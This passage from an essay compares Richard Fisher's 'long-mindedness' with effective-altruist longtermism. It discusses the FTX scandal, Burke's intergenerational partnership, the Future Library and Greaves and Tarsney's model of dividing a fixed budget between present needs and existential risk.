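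Fisher briefly mentions the movement's "other more recent scandals: financial, racial, sexual" in a parenthesis, separately from the dispute over present and future needs, and does not name FTX. The collapse does not come up in his interview with Ivan or in the listed topics of his conversations with Futures Podcast and Converging Dialogues. Meduna's Listener review of his book mentions sharp criticism of longtermists for being too detached from present suffering, but not FTX. There is no basis for counting the scandal among his reasons for not being a longtermist.

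The FTX affair is evidence of poor judgement within the movement. During a management dispute at Alameda in 2017, several staff told Bankman-Fried that the company would collapse under his leadership. They called him reckless and said he preferred doubling down to accepting a lower return. MacAskill knew some of the people who left, and he now thinks the episode foreshadowed what came later. At the time, he worried mainly that Bankman-Fried might not give his fortune away. The success of FTX and the backing of leading investors persuaded him and others that the early complaints were mistaken or out of date. One former Alameda employee kept most of his life savings on FTX.

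This partly excuses MacAskill, since people with more to lose missed the danger too, but the excuse is awkward for a movement that asks donors to trust its assessments of rare disasters. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of his book, blames "epistemic hubris", or overconfidence in one's own knowledge, and criticises him for promoting Bankman-Fried. MacAskill also uses the word "hubris", but about Bankman-Fried, who he thinks was corrupted by success.

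The fraud has much less bearing on longtermism's premises, because whether future people matter and whether anyone can help them do not depend on a donor's honesty. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), another Vox essay, has a section headed "The problem isn't longtermism" and maintains that humanity's long-term course is still worth studying. Bankman-Fried's history also suggests that longtermism is unlikely to have led to his conduct. When MacAskill met him in 2012, Bankman-Fried's main cause was animal welfare, and he said his parents had raised him as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results.

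Critics have a better case against how some people apply the reasoning. Someone who cares only about expected value will take a large risk whenever the possible gain is big enough, and may be willing to sacrifice customers' deposits for it. Any cause with enough at stake carries this danger, but the huge numbers in longtermism make it worse. Guarding against it requires firm rules against fraud, which are compatible with all three premises.

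Money from the wider movement also supported Fisher's book. He disclosed in the Vox essay that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, had made two career-development grants in support of *The Long View*, paid directly to his research assistant and his international publicist. Open Philanthropy is also linked to the academic defence of spending to prevent catastrophes, because the working-paper version of Shulman and Thornley's (2024) chapter lists Shulman as an adviser to the organisation. The grants give readers a reason to check whether Fisher treats longtermists too gently. He leaves the harshest objections to unnamed critics, but he disclosed the grants and says in the same essay that he is not a longtermist.

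## Long-mindedness, the alternative Fisher proposes

Fisher calls his own outlook long-mindedness. It means "seeing where we sit on time's long arc", which involves learning from history and staying aware of how present actions will affect later people. In his newsletter, quoted in Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023), he pairs it with present-mindedness, deliberate attention to the moment that helps people deal with an emergency or enjoy life. He says that anyone who thought about the long term all the time would miss what matters now. He wants people to escape being "time-blinkered", his word for a short-termism so habitual that nobody notices it.

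### Why Fisher changed the word

Fisher used to call this outlook "long-termist", and used the word in his newsletter's first title. By the time his book came out in 2023, he had switched to "long-minded". Andrew Curry, the futures researcher who wrote the Resilience article, says that effective altruists had taken over the older word. The timing fits, since most general readers probably first came across "longtermism" in 2022, through coverage of MacAskill's book.

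Fisher also uses the new word to describe himself, in place of "longtermist" or "neartermist". In *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it*, he explains that he came to reject both labels while working on the book, when he talked to artists, anthropologists, historians and Indigenous thinkers who cared about future generations without putting them first. Their reasons were religious or secular, and they thought on timescales from centuries to millions of years.

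These people are good evidence that the two labels don't cover everyone. But effective altruists use the labels mainly to describe where someone chooses to put their money or working life, and an artist can care deeply about the next century without having faced that choice.

### A duty older than effective altruism

Fisher begins his argument with his family. His daughter's grandchildren or great-grandchildren could live to see 2200, so people he already loves connect him to people he will never meet. The living have also inherited a great deal from the dead. He thinks these ties create a duty to leave the next generation a good inheritance.

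Fisher finds the same idea in Edmund Burke, who wrote in 1790 that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, because the aims of science, art and virtue take many generations to achieve. John Stuart Mill told Parliament in 1866 that the world "is lent to us, not given" and that people must pass it on with interest. In 1992 the vaccine pioneer Jonas Salk asked, "Are we being good ancestors?" Fisher also cites the Seventh Generation principle of the Iroquois Confederacy, which people usually take to mean that decisions should benefit the next seven generations. Some Native American scholars think it could instead refer to the span from great-grandfather to great-grandchild, with the person deciding in the middle.

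Fisher concludes that longtermism is a modern variant of this old principle. He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who helped write parts of *What We Owe the Future* and had suggested a "Burkean longtermism". Fisher thought this wrongly treated the older idea as a version of the newer one.

Longtermists could accept most of this history. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) point out that Ord draws on Burke and that MacAskill takes up Mill's argument for leaving coal in the ground for later generations. But calling longtermism a "variant" hides a difference in the reasons. Barrett and Schmidt distinguish justice, which we owe to particular people, from beneficence, which is a reason to make the world better whether or not we owe it to anyone. Burke's partners have obligations to one another. The standard case for longtermism rests on beneficence,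 so it would apply even to someone who had inherited nothing and had no children. The two approaches agree about next century's nuclear waste, but they can differ over people who are very remote or may never exist.

Burke's partnership also has conservative implications that Fisher leaves out. Like Fisher, Aschenbrenner starts from family in *Burkean Longtermism*, with a great-grandmother who saw the firebombing of Dresden. He argues that people should presume in favour of the habits and institutions they have inherited and distrust bold plans to steer the far future. A longtermist in the Middle Ages, he says, might have decided that the best plan was to spread fundamentalist Christianity by violence. He would rather rely on what has done good for a long time, such as economic growth, and guard against old threats such as war, plague and tyranny. He also worries about falling birth rates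 and is uneasy about secularisation. He admits that this is, in some ways, just conservatism.

Fisher shares Aschenbrenner's humility about the future but not his deference to tradition. He is free to accept only part of Burke's thought, but he doesn't explain how to tell which parts of an inheritance are worth passing on.

### Cattle raids and unread books

One of Fisher's best examples comes from Cecil Abungu, who leads a team collecting cases of long-term thinking in Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, South Africa and Uganda. Abungu wanted to correct a claim in twentieth-century Western philosophy that traditional African communities had no conception of the future. He told Fisher that the Meru of Kenya encouraged their young men to raid a neighbouring community's cattle every year. The raiders left some animals behind so that the next generation could go raiding and win the same status. Abungu said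 the practice was more about flourishing than survival.

The raiders gave up something they could have taken, for the sake of successors who might not yet have been born. They didn't need to estimate how many successors there would be, but they did assume those successors would want the same things, which is a safer assumption for one generation than for fifty. The raiders also stole the cattle from neighbours who had no say in the arrangement. Fisher acknowledges the theft but doesn't draw the lesson that a partnership between generations can be fair to its members and unfair to everyone else.

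His other main example, the Future Library, places no burden on outsiders. The Scottish artist Katie Paterson is growing trees for it in a forest north of Oslo. Each year an author contributes a manuscript that nobody may publish until 2114, when the trees will supply the paper. Margaret Atwood wrote the first, *Scribbler Moon*. The manuscripts are kept in the Silent Room, a small space in Oslo's central library whose design resembles tree rings.

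Fisher attended the handover in 2022, when Tsitsi Dangarembga and Karl Ove Knausgaard delivered their work in front of 200 to 300 people. Almost no adult there will live to read the books, but nobody he met saw the project as a sacrifice. He thought the morning gave people a sense of meaning they could enjoy right away.

That is a real benefit, and calculations about future lives tend to leave it out. But the people who came to the forest chose to be there, and they gave up little beyond a Sunday morning. The writers give up more, since they will never know what most readers think. Even so, we can't tell from the library how people would feel about giving up medical care or a pension for readers in 2114.

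### Temporal virtues and the legacy of choice

Fisher suggests that longtermists look at virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character instead of rules or results. He proposes four "temporal virtues" to practise for the sake of future people: benevolence, conscientiousness, temperance and humility. The Meru raiders, for instance, showed temperance. He says he isn't qualified to work out how these virtues fit with longtermism and hopes a philosopher will.

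Fisher treats long-mindedness largely as a habit of attention. He told Ivan in June 2023 that for him it begins with "family, friends, generations". He had once looked back at ten-year-old headlines on the BBC News page to ask how many of the stories had mattered, and he now tries to commission journalism about slower trends. He also blamed quarterly reporting for making company leaders less willing to invest in research. He devoted a newsletter issue to the dangers of long-term thinking, and in the line that Reletter reproduces from it, he called them traps to avoid.

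People a century ago could not have imagined all of today's needs and values, and we are no better placed to predict those of our successors. This humility leads Fisher to his most definite proposal, that the greatest legacy anyone can leave is choice. If later generations can decide their own path in a sustainable world, he says, "that is enough".

This advice counts against extinction, irreversible environmental damage and permanent dictatorship, all of which would take decisions away from later people. Longtermists have reasons to agree. Barrett and Schmidt argue that we should avoid entrenching any values for the very long term while we are unsure which are right, and that free societies are less likely to entrench them.

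The advice is less helpful when both options preserve some choices for future people. Burning coal to industrialise a poor country leaves later generations richer and better educated, with more careers to choose from. It also leaves them a hotter climate and less coal. Someone who wants to maximise choice has to decide which choices matter most, and that means judging what future people will need.

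### Dividing a fixed budget

A health minister with a fixed budget may have to choose between more hospital beds this winter and a stockpile for a pandemic that might never come. A minister who is both long-minded and present-minded would keep the pandemic and this winter's patients in mind, but would still need another way to decide how many beds to give up for the stockpile.

How serious this gap is depends on how much the future needs. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), later a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney explain why estimates vary so much by separating a minimal form of strong longtermism from an expansive one. On the minimal form, philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct far more resources to existential risks from technology, which might take less than 2% of world income. On the expansive form, effects on the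 far future decide which option is best in nearly every situation, and would still do so even if more than half of world income already went to the far future. They think the usual arguments support only the minimal form.

In their worked example, the world can spend its income on present consumption or on reducing existential risk. They assume that returns to both are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, and an extra dollar does half as much good once spending has doubled. The world starts by spending 0.001% of its income on existential risk. People in extreme poverty live on about $500 a year, and giving everyone in the world that amount would take 4% of world income.

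Suppose an extra dollar spent on existential risk now does ten times as much good as an extra dollar for someone in extreme poverty. The advantage disappears once spending on risk has grown tenfold, to 0.01%. At that point the two uses are equally good at the margin, with 4% going to consumption and 0.01% to risk, a ratio of 400 to 1. Under logarithmic returns, the same ratio is best however much there is to divide, so the share for existential risk should be

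1 ÷ 401 ≈ 0.25% of world income.

Now suppose the extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good. Spending on risk has to reach 10% before the advantage disappears, which makes the best ratio 10 to 4 in favour of risk. Its share should then be

10 ÷ 14 ≈ 71% of world income.

That would leave each person about $3,570 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists believe the advantage is ten to one or less, while others put it at 10,000 to one or more. They think the evidence is compatible with both views.

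Fisher is nearly correct that nobody has to choose if the right share is 0.25%, but if it is 71%, he must either accept an enormous sacrifice or say that the living have a stronger claim. Burke's partnership supports the second answer, because the living are partners too, but Fisher would then be ranking present needs above future ones.

He might still avoid the conflict if the best ways to protect the future also improve life now. Greaves and Tarsney describe a bleak world in which most people work to prevent catastrophes, live on rice and beans and go without much healthcare. They contrast it with a world where specialised safety work soon yields little more and the best remaining protection is good government and a free, prosperous, well-educated population. They find the bleak world somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel. The second world is very close to what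 Fisher hopes for, though his examples from art and tradition cannot show that spending on the future would lead to it.

### People thousands of years away

A duty based on relationships seems bound to weaken with distance. Barrett and Schmidt discuss theories in which people owe justice only to those who share their institutions or exchange benefits with them. Such ties are probably weaker between generations than within one, and they may eventually disappear.

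A simple example, not Fisher's, shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose each generation gives the next 90% of the weight it gives itself, and that these reductions compound. The seventh generation from now gets 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The hundredth, roughly 3,000 years away, gets 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

The fading has an advantage for Fisher. If every generation is the same size, the weights of all future generations add up to

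0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9,

so the whole future counts for at most nine times as much as the present generation, however long humanity lasts. The huge numbers behind "mathematical blackmail" never arise. The price is that someone born in 3,000 years counts for almost nothing, and a longtermist would call that prejudice.

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that our lives would be less authentic and less meaningful if we cared as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. He thinks this undermines at least the strongest versions of longtermism, but he still finds it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now. His argument is probably the best philosophical support for Fisher's position, since it explains why favouring our contemporaries could be reasonable without excusing neglect of the far future.

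A chain of generations can also help people in the distant future, even if nobody in the chain has them in mind. Fisher gives the example of the Jingu shrine, which followers of Shinto have kept rebuilding for over 1,300 years. Each generation only had to hand the practice on to the next. This works for things that people must renew within a lifetime, but less well for harms that last much longer. Barrett and Schmidt note that most of the carbon dioxide people emit today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but 20–35% can stay for thousands of years. Concern for grandchildren is a reason to cut emissions, but it accounts for only part of that damage.

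Fisher mentions the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, who campaigned in the 1990s for a bill of rights for future generations, including a right to an undamaged Earth. One supporter built a wooden boat and sailed from France to New York to deliver a barrel of petitions to the United Nations. A right to an undamaged Earth would belong to someone born in 5000 as much as to a grandchild, so it would reach further than concern that depends on family feeling. It also brings back the equal treatment across time that longtermists ask for.

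### Democracy and people who cannot vote

Fisher wants humility, democracy and pluralism to restrain any attempt to shape the future, because the future "belongs to everyone". Barrett and Schmidt explain that longtermists need such restraint because a government that imposed their policies might well be acting illegitimately. Common theories require a legitimate government to have its citizens' consent, to make laws that all reasonable citizens could accept, or to act on the results of a fair democratic procedure, and most citizens don't vote for longtermist policies.

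A longtermist could reply that existential risk is an emergency that justifies emergency powers. Barrett and Schmidt answer that few theorists believe a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. They add that a permanent state of emergency should alarm longtermists too, since a government could use it to entrench bad values or totalitarian rule. Fisher's restraint therefore has support even from people who accept that the stakes are very high.

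Future people are harder to fit into Fisher's account. One democratic principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If 100 trillion future people each had a vote, the eight billion now alive would hold about 0.008% of the total, and the large numbers Fisher distrusts would again dominate decisions. If future people have no voice, the living can always outvote them. Fisher points to milder arrangements, such as the commissioner for future generations in Wales, a post that went to its second holder in December 2022. Such an official can speak for later generations without outvoting the present one.

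There is also some evidence that democracies already serve future generations better than other governments do. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation between democracy and "intergenerational solidarity". Since most rich countries are democracies, wealth may explain part of the result.

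### What a modest longtermist could accept

Someone who thinks the long-term future is one key priority among several could accept nearly all of this. They could agree with Burke, plant trees in Oslo, want governments to respect democratic limits, and admit that they care more about their own children than about strangers in the year 5000. In one respect Fisher is more ambitious than Greaves and Tarsney's minimal longtermist, who addresses only a small group of decision-makers. Fisher wants the long view to be part of everyone's life, though he asks for much less money.

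The disagreement would begin with Fisher's claim that leaving people a choice is "enough". Barrett and Schmidt use the term sufficientarian for theories on which we owe future people only some minimum standard. Fisher's standard, autonomy in a sustainable world, is a generous minimum, but the duty still ends once it is met. A longtermist who reasons from beneficence sees no such endpoint, because if people could make a good future much better with little sacrifice, that would still be worth doing.

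Long-mindedness and longtermism also differ on extinction. Barrett and Schmidt ask whom we would have treated unjustly if no future people ever existed. The same question applies to protecting future people's choices, because nobody would exist to be deprived of them. Fisher can still object that extinction would harm the living. He can also say that it would end the work the dead began, a reason Burke would have recognised. Parfit counted the missing generations themselves as a loss, which neither of these reasons does.
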